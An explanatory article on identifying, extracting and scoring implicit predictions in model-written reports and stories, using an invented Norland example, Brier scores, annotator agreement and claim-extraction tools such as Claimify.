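# Extracting and scoring implicit predictions in long-form language model outputs

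## What an implicit prediction is and how forecasts are scored

Language models write market reports, policy scenarios and stories, and much of this writing concerns the future. It contains implicit predictions: statements about the future that a text asserts, presupposes or implies without presenting them as forecasts with a probability. The following sentence comes from an invented report that a model wrote in December 2026 about the invented country of Norland:

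> "When Norland's grid battery opens next spring, evening power prices will already have begun to fall, and the government, likely to lose its majority in the June election, will claim the credit."

Somebody who believes this sentence will expect, among other things, a battery to open, prices to fall and an election to go badly for the government. Nobody asked the model for these forecasts. The sentence contains no number, and the only word that hints at a probability is "likely", which applies only to the election.

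The sentence also depends on things that are already true or false. Norland's government must hold a majority now, or it could not lose one. A factual commitment is a statement like this about the past or present, which the text depends on and a reader can check today. A "claim" is one self-contained statement taken from a text, either a prediction or a factual commitment.

Factual commitments can be checked without waiting for an outcome, so they show what checking a whole text can reveal. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies, split the memos into 77,272 financial claims and compared each claim with official sources. They found only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims refuted, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim, because the average memo had about 54 claims.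 Errors scattered at random at those rates would have reached roughly half the memos or more, so they probably cluster in some of them. Similarly, a figure for the average claim in the Norland report and a figure for the whole report can give a reader very different impressions of it.

### Forecasting benchmarks and ordinary prose

Most evidence on how well models forecast comes from benchmarks in which models give probabilities for precise questions. For example, in spring 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI forecasting programs ("bots"), asked whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a share offering before March 15. The platform's standard prompt for yes/no questions includes the question, background, a news summary, today's date and the resolution criteria (the date, threshold and source that will settle the question). The model must then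 describe how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, before finishing with a line of the form "Probability: ZZ%".

On questions like these, the best AI systems are now roughly level with the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 on the institute's own benchmark, though its comparison with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, extrapolates from forecasts they made in 2024.

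It would be a mistake to apply these results to the Norland report, partly because leading benchmark entries involve much more than a model writing text. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two strong entries from late 2025. One gave a model search tools, generated eight forecasts per question and averaged them. The other broke each question into sub-questions, retrieved recent material, ran an ensemble of models and had a further model review their reasoning. If a prediction market had a price for the event and the forecast differed significantly from it, a model could revise the forecast. A sentence in a report is usually written in a single pass, without averaging across drafts.

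The market price deserves particular suspicion. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) counted 442 forecasters on ForecastBench that scored worse on market questions than the price they were given, and none that beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Matching superforecasters when given the price is still an achievement, but it doesn't show what the model would have predicted without it. Norland's election might have a betting market, but there is almost certainly none on who will take credit for cheaper electricity.

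The form of the writing may also change the forecast. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave twelve models the same 334 questions and news summaries twice, once asking for a probability directly and once asking for a script, set on the day the question resolves, featuring the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock. Lu measured error with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Eleven of the twelve models did worse in the script, including OpenAI's o3, whose score rose from 0.135 to 0.199.

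An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, asked ChatGPT-4 about events of 2022, which were not in its training data. They got significantly more accurate answers from stories in which characters looked back on those events than from direct questions. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, and both used models that are now old, so even the direction of the effect is unclear for current models. But in both studies, changing only the form of the request changed accuracy, which is enough reason to test prose separately.

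On a benchmark, someone other than the forecaster picks the questions, whereas a report's author chooses which predictions to state and which to leave out. This selective reporting affects any score later computed from the text. In fiction, the events described may have little to do with what the model would forecast if asked, since a government can fall simply because that serves the plot.

### Resolution, calibration and discrimination

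To score a prediction, somebody first has to establish whether it came true. This step is resolution. (Statisticians also use "resolution" for a property of forecasts, which goes by the name of discrimination in what follows.)

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. We therefore can't tell whether the Norland report is well calibrated from its text alone. A cautious tone is not evidence of calibration, because cautious forecasts can be miscalibrated if the events turn out to be near certainties.

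Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate events that occur from events that do not. A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. Suppose that 30 of 100 events occur. A forecaster who gives every event 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the events at all. Another forecaster gives 90% to the 30 events that occur and 10% to the 70 that don't. This forecaster has perfect discrimination but slightly imperfect calibration, because the events given 90% happened every time. Most people would much prefer the second forecaster's advice.

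### The Brier score

The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability for event i, oᵢ is its outcome and N is the number of events. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not. Of the two forecasters above, the one who always gives 30% scores 0.21 and the other scores 0.01.

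Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Li, Li and Cong (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 give the same yes/no call with very different confidence. If the event occurs, they score about 0.20 and 0.003. If it doesn't, they score about 0.30 and 0.90. Counting right and wrong calls would treat the two forecasts as equal, so anyone scoring the Norland sentence needs a probability for "likely" and for the parts with no such word, which is harder.

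A Brier score needs a baseline to be meaningful. Li and colleagues gave models only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or market prices. On roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after the main training cutoffs, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting the base rate, the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored about 0.216. Knowing what each question was about therefore improved on the base-rate score by only 0.024 to 0.033. The models lacked the tools that the leading benchmark entries rely on, so these scores measure how well a model can forecast from memory, which may be closer to the conditions under which it writes an unresearched report.

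The score also splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

The last term depends only on the events. It is largest when half of them occur and zero when all or none do, so a text full of safe predictions can score well without skill. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Two models that each write a report on Norland will seldom predict the same set of events, so their scores will seldom be directly comparable.

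### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold, and only by stating that one. The proof takes one line. Let q be the forecaster's true probability and p the one stated. The event occurs with probability q and then costs (1 − p)². Otherwise it costs p². The expected score is therefore

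q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term on the right. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30.

Other rules that look just as reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between probability and outcome, not squared, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 0.7 but only 0.30 for falsely claiming certainty, so anyone who understood the rule would exaggerate.

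But strict propriety's guarantee applies only to a forecaster who is trying to score well and who answers a fixed set of questions with numbers. A model writing about Norland may not have been optimizing for the score, and it gave no numbers. It could also leave out anything it was uncertain about, which strict propriety doesn't discourage.

It is also unclear whether a model has a "true probability" at all. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this by asking models for the probability that a patient had a given condition and, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured everything the model knew about the condition, the decision would carry no extra information about whether the patient had it. The decisions did carry extra information, so they reflected knowledge that the stated probabilities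 left out. This discrepancy was small for the strongest models, which is encouraging for benchmarks that ask models for a number. With prose, a reader has to infer the number from the wording, and that interpretation can also differ from whatever guided the model.

### Agreement between annotators

Readers sometimes interpret the same text differently. One annotator may count "will claim the credit" as a prediction, while another may treat it as rhetoric. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often independent annotators give the same label, and it usually needs a correction for chance. If two annotators each label 90% of sentences "no prediction" at random, they will agree on about 82% of all sentences.

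Cohen's kappa makes this correction for two annotators. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. If the two annotators above agree on 90% of sentences, their kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of events in model-written stories, reports kappas from 0.628 to 0.849 between a model's labels and the majority view of three people, depending on the attribute. Those values cover only the 175 events that all three people had accepted as main events, which may well have excluded the harder cases.

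Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can count small disagreements on an ordered scale less than large ones.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical ratings, such as the probabilities that several readers attach to "likely". It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. Some versions count it as disagreement when one rater is always ten points above the others, while other versions ignore such constant differences, so a reported value should include the version used.

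### The steps from text to score

Scoring a text like the Norland report takes six steps, and mistakes in one step carry over to later ones. For instance, a prediction that an annotator misses at the second step never reaches the sixth.

1. Decide which statements count as predictions.
2. Find those statements in the text.
3. Split compound statements into claims that can come true or fail separately.
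4. Assign each claim an inferred probability, which is the probability that readers take the text to express, whatever they believe themselves.
5. Resolve each claim once the evidence is in.
6. Score the probabilities against the outcomes.

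## Deciding which statements count as predictions

Coders should write down what counts as a prediction before anyone reads the text. A coder who knows that Norland's government kept its majority may want to dismiss a forecast of its defeat as rhetoric. Written rules still require judgement, but they make it harder for coders to favour a particular result, and they let a second coder repeat the work.

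The rules can also change the number of predictions to score. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 3,881 judgments from about six years of reports by a Canadian government intelligence unit. The unit's analysts and managers classed 59.7% of them as unconditional forecasts, 15.0% as conditional forecasts and 25.3% as explanations of past or current events. Mandel and Barnes scored only the unconditional forecasts, and including the conditional ones would have increased the number scored by about a quarter. They also counted a judgment only once if a report repeated it. This rule is sensible for model-written reports too, because they often state their main findings in both the summary and the body.

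*Rules for Composing Event Statements* (2011) is a good precedent for a full set of rules. It is the coding protocol for *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), in which Lehner, Michelson and colleagues scored 14 documents about international politics. Coders listed every current and future event in a document and gave each one a time span, choosing a representative period if the document was vague about dates. They removed words such as "likely", because a later step recovers the probability, but otherwise kept the original wording, however vague. A coder who sharpens a phrase like "seriously damaged" may end up scoring a forecast that the author never made.

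### Asserted, presupposed and implied predictions

Asserted predictions are easy to identify because they are direct statements that something will happen, such as "Evening power prices will already have begun to fall". Coders should list every one, whether or not it contains a word like "likely" or "forecast".

A presupposed prediction is one that a sentence takes for granted while stating something else. Coders can find these by negating the main statement and checking what the sentence still assumes. For example, "When the battery opens next spring, prices will have begun to fall" and "When the battery opens next spring, prices will not have begun to fall" both assume that the battery will open. Coders should list such an event separately if it lies in the future and could realistically fail to happen, which excludes events like the arrival of spring.

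Lehner and colleagues did not always list presupposed events as separate predictions. *Reader Instructions*, the form on which their readers entered probabilities, includes the prediction that an Iranian cleric will join the Assembly of Experts "when elections take place in 2006". If the elections had slipped to 2007, it would have been unclear whether that prediction had failed or lapsed. If the election is listed separately, the delay counts as its own error, and coders can decide in advance how to treat the prediction about the cleric in that case.

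People tend to take for granted what they are sure of, so presupposed predictions are often easy to get right and inflate a text's score. Coders should therefore label them so that the score can be computed with and without them.

Implied predictions are harder to identify. Suppose the Norland report also mentions that the opposition leader has begun interviewing candidates for finance minister. Many readers will conclude that the opposition is going to win, yet the author could add "though she will probably lose" without contradiction. Coders should list an implied prediction only if several of them independently write down the same one, and they should keep implied predictions separate from the others.

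It can also be unclear whether a question counts as a prediction. *Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026) excludes speculative questions such as "Will Bitcoin rise?" unless the tweet's author clearly implies an answer. Under the paper's annotation rules, GPT-4o's labels for whether a tweet was predictive agreed fairly well with manual ones (Cohen's kappa 0.75). But annotators also had to ignore most unclear predictions and pick only the dominant one in each tweet, so agreement would probably be lower on a long report.

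### The five predictions in the Norland sentence

Under these rules, the Norland sentence contains five predictions:

| | Prediction | How the sentence commits to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The grid battery opens in spring 2027 | Presupposed ("when … opens") |
| B | Evening power prices begin to fall before it opens | Asserted |
| C | Norland holds an election in June 2027 | Presupposed ("the June election") |
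| D | The government loses its majority in that election | Asserted in an aside, with "likely" |
| E | The government claims the credit for the lower prices | Asserted |

The year comes from the report's date, December 2026, so coders need to know when a model wrote a text. Some of the predictions also depend on others. D can't come true unless C does, and E, that the government will claim the credit when the battery opens, is hard to judge if the battery never opens. E is still not a conditional prediction, because "when", unlike "if", commits the author to the battery opening.

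The list of predictions excludes the claim that the government has a majority today, which is a factual commitment. It also excludes the sentence's hint that the government won't deserve the credit, because no future event would settle that.

### Conditions, possibilities and other people's forecasts

Coders should record "if rates fall, then house prices will rise" as a single prediction with its condition attached, because it links the two events without predicting that either will happen. The prediction about house prices counts towards the score only if rates fall.

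Lehner and colleagues say their protocol excludes conditional forecasts, but its written rules are looser. One worked example uses a sentence from a US intelligence estimate saying that greater pluralism in Muslim-majority countries would ease some of the grievances that jihadists exploit. The coded list includes the prediction that there will be greater pluralism, although the estimate contains no such prediction. It counts towards the score unless a coder later labels the event as hypothetical or as a policy recommendation.

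*Rules for Composing Event Statements* also includes a separate test of causal links. A link from A to B counts as accurate if both events happen or neither does. An author could score very well on this test by attaching dramatic consequences to far-fetched conditions. Dropping a prediction when its condition fails prevents this.

Statements that an event is merely possible need a different rule. "Norland could join the customs union by 2028" is compatible with either outcome, so coders should leave it out of the main score. They should still list the event, mark it as merely possible and report how many such events there were. Discarding speculation entirely, as some automatic extraction systems do, would reward vagueness, because an author could escape scoring altogether by writing "could" everywhere.

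A large share of forecasts can lack a clear probability. In the 2014 study by Mandel and Barnes, about 16% of the unconditional forecasts used terms such as "could" or "might" and had no numerical probability. Treating these as 50% forecasts raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still very good. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), covered 3,622 forecasts, but Mandel and Barnes could translate the wording of only 2,013 into probabilities. A score that leaves out the other 44% may not be representative of the reports the forecasts came from.

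Attributed forecasts will be common when a model writes from sources. "Norland's central bank expects inflation to fall below 2%" is a factual claim about the bank. The forecast also becomes the author's own prediction if the author endorses it, for instance by adding "so mortgages will get cheaper". Lehner and colleagues counted attributed statements as predictions more readily. One of their documents, by the defence publisher Jane's, described a growing conviction in Washington that Tehran was pursuing nuclear weapons. The coders turned this into a prediction that Tehran would pursue them in 2006. Readers then had to judge how probable the author thought this was from a sentence about what people in Washington thought.

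### Advice and plans

Advice often rests on a forecast. A writer who says that "Norland should build a second battery before demand outgrows the first" assumes that demand will outgrow the first. Coders should list the growth in demand as a prediction, but not the construction of the second battery, since the writer hasn't predicted that Norland will follow the advice. If the writer says that a second battery will prevent blackouts, that is a conditional prediction. Under a similar provision in *Rules for Composing Event Statements*, coders label recommended actions as "policy" events, and the calibration analysis leaves out any event that depends on one.

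Saying that someone plans to do something is different from predicting that they will do it. The forecasting company Stratfor mentioned Sudan's "plans to double oil output" by the end of 2006, and *Reader Instructions* turned this into a prediction that Sudan would double it. It would be safer to treat such a statement as a factual claim that the plan exists, unless the author writes as if the plan will succeed.

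Corporate promises are also hard to classify, because some are little more than polite convention. *Ebisu* (2026), a benchmark of language models on Japanese financial text, includes a task in which annotators rate how strongly an answer commits the speaker to future action. Hedges and conditions lower the rating, and a conventional phrase meaning roughly "we will endeavour to" does not by itself count as a commitment. However, each answer gets one overall rating, so the scheme can't be used to count predictions.

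### Can annotators agree on what a prediction is?

Some of the best evidence comes from *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. It sorts sentences into seven categories: personal experience, quantities in the past or present, correlation or causation, current laws or rules, predictions, other claims, and sentences that make no claim. Eighty volunteers recruited through the charity's newsletter produced 28,100 annotations of 6,304 sentences from UK political TV subtitles. They saw each sentence with the two before it and could choose only one category, so the Norland sentence would have counted as one prediction at most.

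A majority of annotators agreed on a category for 4,080 sentences, and 181 of these (4.4%) were predictions. The share is probably higher in a market report than in a television debate.

Krippendorff's alpha for the seven categories was 0.46, which is only moderate. The researchers then reduced the categories to "claim" and "not a claim" in two ways. One raised alpha to 0.70 but left out predictions, so it is not evidence that people can recognise them. The other counted predictions as claims, and alpha was 0.53.

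When volunteers disagreed about whether something was a prediction, the most common alternative was "not a claim" (103 disagreements), followed by "other type of claim" (87). Fewer disagreements (42) were over past or present quantities. Volunteers seem to have had less trouble telling the future from the present than deciding whether the speaker had claimed anything definite, which is also the difficulty with "will claim the credit".

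The example given for this category begins "Indeed, the IFS says that school funding will have fallen by 5%", referring to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute. Under the rule for attributed forecasts above, "indeed" makes this the speaker's prediction as well as the institute's. Without that word, the sentence might only report what the institute had published.

An early version of Full Fact's scheme also distinguished explicit from implicit claims. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues dropped the distinction because a fact-checker has to check the claim either way. The distinction matters more for predictions, because the later stages include inferring a probability, and readers may interpret a hint in very different ways. An author can also disown a hint more easily than an assertion. The distinction is therefore worth keeping, but as a separate label, so that two coders who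 disagree about whether C is presupposed or implied can still agree that it belongs on the list.

### Does fiction commit its author to anything?

If a novelist writes that Norland's government falls and the real government survives, nobody accuses the novelist of a bad forecast, and it would be odd to judge a model more strictly for writing the same novel. But when a model writes a story about the near future, it may well fill the story with events it would also predict if asked for a forecast.

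Pham and Cunningham tried to exploit this in mid-2023. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data stopped in September 2021, and asked about events up to September 2022. For the 2022 Academy Awards, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times, for 100 trials in all. GPT-4 named the actual winner in the following shares of trials:

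| Award and actual winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor: Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor: Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress: Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress: Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture: *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

The gap is large, but refusals explain part of it. When asked directly about best actor, GPT-4 declined to predict in almost half of the trials and named several people in another 26%. It named one person in only 26 trials, and 19 of those (73%) named Smith. For best actress, it made no pick in 40% of trials, so Chastain's share of the remaining answers was about 22%. The stories were still more accurate for both awards, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

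GPT-4's perfect record on Kotsur could also mean that it had seen some later news. To check, Pham and Cunningham asked the models about lottery numbers, a basketball tournament and the highest-grossing films of early 2022, and the models failed every time. These failures make a leak less likely but don't rule it out.

Repetition across stories was not a reliable sign of accuracy. GPT-3.5 incorrectly named J. K. Simmons best supporting actor in 83% of its stories and Olivia Colman best actress in 69%.

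The economic stories show more about commitment. Both models refused every direct request for inflation and unemployment figures but supplied them in fiction. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, GPT-4's range of unemployment figures included the true rate in every month. When the speaker was an unnamed economist lecturing to students, the figures became less accurate from about March 2022. Adding the true information that Russia had invaded Ukraine made Powell's figures less accurate. Pham and Cunningham chose the format to push the model into "committing to a prediction", but if the figures change with the speaker, it is hard to see which of them the model is committed to.

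Lu's script experiment suggests the opposite, since eleven of twelve models forecast worse in fiction than when asked directly. The exception, Qwen3-235B, improved only slightly, from 0.192 to 0.187. On a further 130 questions, ten of the twelve did worse in fiction, though o3's score worsened less than before (from 0.138 to 0.154).

However, the prompts in this experiment differed in more than the use of fiction. The direct prompt asked for base rates and arguments on both sides, while the story prompt asked for a script of under 150 words about forecasters who are never wrong. Lu specified that they are never wrong because the characters otherwise sometimes dwelt on a mistaken forecast. A short script leaves little room for visible reasoning, which could account for some of the loss. Current models also usually answer forecasting questions when asked, so stories probably gain less from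 getting around refusals than they once did.

Both experiments test whether a story contains information about the future. Measuring accuracy can't show whether the model is asserting that the events in the story will happen. GPT-4's scenes contained a good deal of information about the best actor award, but a scene in which a presenter reads out Will Smith's name is not an assertion that he will win. A model can also assert something in a report while knowing nothing about it. The distinction matters most when testing honesty, because comparing a model's prose with the probabilities it gives when asked directly is a fair test only where the prose asserts something.

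Coders should record events in a story separately and never pool them with the predictions in a report. They also need to see the prompt, because if the user asked for a story in which the government falls, its fall is not evidence of what the model would predict.

How to classify the events in a scenario depends on how the author introduces it. If the author presents the scenario as what they expect to happen, its events are asserted predictions. If the author offers it as one possibility among several, its events are conditional on its premise. *Rules for Composing Event Statements* tells coders not to "agonize" over whether an event is purely hypothetical, because the choice will hardly affect the results. That may be true of an intelligence estimate with a few hypothetical passages, but in a model-written scenario the choice can determine whether the text contains any unconditional predictions.

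## Finding the predictions in a long text

A coder could apply the rules above to the Norland sentence in a few minutes. A whole report takes much longer, and comparing several models may require hundreds of reports, so most project teams will want software to find the predictions. The best-developed tools come from fact-checking. They perform claim extraction, which turns a text into a list of claims that a checker can look up separately.

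*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a good example of such a tool. Claimify handles statements about the past and present well, but it throws away many forecasts. Its method is still a useful starting point, because each stage needs only a limited change to keep them.

### How Claimify works

Claimify takes a question and a model's answer, splits the answer into sentences and passes each sentence through three stages. At each stage, a language model receives the question, the sentence and some surrounding text, usually the five sentences before it.

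In the first stage, selection, the model decides whether a sentence contains anything specific that a fact-checker could verify. It can discard the sentence, keep it, or rewrite it without the unverifiable parts. For example, given a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, the model keeps the number and removes "mind blowing". Claimify runs this stage three times and keeps a sentence only if at least two runs find something verifiable.

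The next step is disambiguation. To understand "They will update the policy next year", a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and when the sentence was written. Other sentences have grammar that allows more than one reading. The model assesses whether readers with the same context would probably agree on one interpretation. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that interpretation explicit. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

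Finally, decomposition splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own. The model puts inferred context in square brackets so that a reviewer can see what it added, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

### Testing the extracted claims

Metropolitansky and Larson judge a list of claims by three tests:

- Entailment: if the text is true, each claim must be true as well.
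- Coverage: the claims should include all the verifiable information in the text and leave out the rest.
- Decontextualisation: each claim should keep its meaning outside its passage.

This section uses precision and recall to measure coverage. Precision is the share of extracted items that belong on the list of predictions. Recall is the share of items belonging on the list that the method extracted. A method that extracts only one obvious prediction has high precision and low recall, while a method that extracts everything has high recall and low precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low.

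The decontextualisation test checks whether an extracted claim has lost context that affects whether evidence supports it. Suppose a text mentions that John Smith defended government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is just "John Smith supports government regulations". A model writes a second version with all the available context, and a search engine looks for evidence on each version. The extracted claim fails if evidence supports one version but not the other.

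Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. GPT-4o ran all four methods and did most of the judging:

| | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims entailed by the text | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 89.1% |
| Coverage: precision | 96.7% | 98.6% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Coverage: recall | 87.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
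| Coverage: F1 | 91.9% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 86.3% |
| Claims passing the context test (Google) | 80.6% | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| Sentences yielding at least one claim | 58.3% | 40.4% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Claimify has the best balance of precision and recall. VeriScore's claims are just as faithful to the text, but it misses almost half of the verifiable content. The methods differ little on the context test, which about a fifth of each method's claims fail. Claimify's recall is somewhat overstated, because the coverage figures exclude sentences it discarded as ambiguous.

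### Why forecasts disappear

Claimify's selection stage rejected the sentence "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan" because "could" made it speculative. In a sentence about threatened organisms, it kept the threats but cut the warning that the organisms might not survive much longer. These decisions make sense for a fact-checker, since no evidence available today could settle either forecast.

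The same decisions also raise a method's coverage scores. The instructions for labelling the Copilot sentences classed "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as speculation and therefore not a claim, so a method that kept such a sentence would usually lose precision. This may partly explain why SAFE and DnD, which extract something from nearly every sentence, had lower precision. They might be better starting points for finding predictions, though the experiment doesn't show whether they preserve forecasts accurately.

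Some forecasts survive. Claimify's instructions tell the model to keep "Some economists anticipate the new regulation will immediately double production costs", which is a factual claim about economists. A worked example also keeps a statement that certain companies "will be required" to spend 2% of their profits on environmental projects. So the list will tend to keep forecasts that are other people's, or specific and firmly worded, and lose the author's own hedged ones. That would be a serious problem for measuring calibration, because few of the remaining predictions would be ones that readers would give a middling probability.

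Evaluations of model-written text still use extractors of this type. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which measures both how many relevant facts a text includes and how many of its claims are correct, uses VeriScore's extraction procedure unchanged. On the Copilot answers, VeriScore kept only about 3% of the content labelled unverifiable in explicit form. A good factuality score from such a system is therefore weak evidence that a text's forecasts are accurate.

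### Changing the selection stage

The selection stage should keep any statement that commits the text's author to something a later reader could find true or false. "This could revolutionize transplantation" would stay on the list, marked as merely possible and left out of the main score, as the previous section recommends. Factual claims would also stay, with a separate label.

Swamy, Ritter and de Marneffe (2017), in *i have a feeling trump will win*, built a detector around a similar question. They collected tweets about contests such as the Oscars and asked annotators whether each tweet's author believed a given contender would win. They asked separately whether the author wanted that contender to win, because "I really want Leonardo to win at the Oscars!" expresses a hope without forecasting a win. Model-written reports probably contain fewer such exclamations, but "Norland deserves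 cheaper power" raises the same problem.

The detector was a simple statistical classifier, and current models should do much better, but its results still illustrate the trade-off between precision and recall that comes with any extractor. At a strict setting, 80.1% of the tweets it marked as predicting a win did predict one (precision), but it found only 44.3% of all the tweets that did (recall). At a looser setting, recall rose to 83.1% and precision fell to 58.7%. I expect a looser setting to be better for scoring a report, because a reviewer can quickly delete a false positive but has to reread the whole text to find a missed prediction.

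Selecting sentences by cue words takes less computation than showing the model every sentence. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) describes a system that looks for cues such as "will", "could" and "we plan to" in suitable sections of research papers, then uses a trained classifier and a language model to identify the plans for future work. This makes sense for a collection of 23,113 papers. But the Norland sentence, in which the battery "opens next spring", has no cue word, and a scenario written as history may contain hardly any. For a single report, it is safer to show the model every sentence.

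Selection can also depend on background knowledge. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) searches Wikipedia for the people, places and organisations named in a sentence before deciding whether the sentence is checkable. This helped in most of the configurations tested, though the size of the improvement varied with the model and the dataset. An extractor could use a similar search to check whether "the June election" is already scheduled or is itself the author's prediction.

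### Recovering dates and other missing context

Claimify's disambiguation stage discarded a sentence that cited CNN and said solar power might become the main source of US electricity only "10 years from now". The model's stated reasons were that nothing in the question or context showed what year "now" was, and that the forecast might have been CNN's or the writer's own.

Neither reason justifies dropping the prediction. Whoever runs the extraction usually knows when the model wrote the text and can supply that date. If the source of the forecast remains unclear, the extractor can list the prediction with both readings and let coders apply the rule for attributed forecasts. This stage should flag ambiguous sentences rather than discard them, because discarding them would reward unclear writing.

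Many predictions have no date in their own sentence, but the date may be elsewhere in the text. An extractor could find it in the same way that *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recovers citations. *DEER* evaluates reports by "deep research" systems, which search the web and write up what they find. These reports don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so *DEER* uses a model to identify the earlier sentences on which a claim depends and gives the claim their citations as well. Similarly, if a section headed "2028" begins with an election and a later paragraph says "the new government cuts fuel duty", the extractor would date the cut to 2028.

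When a prediction has no date, a published schedule can sometimes supply one. Tomás Ravalli, who scores a football pundit's predictions from video transcripts, matches each undated prediction to a fixture within 45 days of the video's publication. The same method would work for most elections and central bank meetings, but not for a prediction like "the government will claim the credit", which isn't tied to a scheduled event.

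If none of these methods produces a date, the extractor should leave the field blank. Coders can then choose a representative period, as Lehner and colleagues did, and record that they chose it. A guessed date is worse than a missing one if it looks like the author's own, because readers won't know to question it.

### Changing the decomposition stage

Decomposition needs less change. In its worked example, Claimify extracts the claim that Jane has an organisation called CleanTech from a phrase about Jane and "her organization CleanTech", even though the sentence only presupposes that claim. Applied to a statement about the future, the same step would turn "when Norland's grid battery opens next spring" into "Norland's grid battery opens [in spring 2027]".

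The extractor should also store the original sentence with each claim, so that a reader can see which prediction a word like "likely" qualifies. It must keep any conditions attached to the claim they limit. The next section covers the harder problem of how finely to split a sentence.

The context test needs replacing, because almost any forecast would pass it. If the search finds no support for either version of a claim, Metropolitansky and Larson count the two verdicts as a match. A search today will seldom find evidence that a future event has happened, so "the government loses its majority" would pass without a country or a date. A better test for predictions would be whether any plausible outcome would make one version true and the other false.

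### Content that the text leaves unsaid

Even a good decomposition stage can miss predictions that are only implied, because it works from what the sentence contains. Fact-checkers have a similar problem with political claims. In January 2021 a Facebook post claimed that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, had bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order about electric vehicles. The post implied insider trading without mentioning it, so a checker who looked only at the amount and the date would have missed the accusation.

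*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) used this example in a study of 1,200 political claims. Two annotators from a team of eight read each claim with a professional fact-checker's explanation and wrote the yes/no questions that the explanation answered. On average, a claim yielded about two literal questions, which follow from its wording, and one implied question, such as whether Pelosi's purchases were improper insider trading.

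Chen and colleagues then trained a language model to write the questions from the claim alone. On a sample of 50 claims, it recovered 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When they also gave it the fact-checker's explanation, the figures rose to 95% and 50%. The model was small and is now old, so the low figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the improvement suggests that part of the difficulty was missing background. However, the explanation also contained much of the answer, so ordinary background reading would probably help less.

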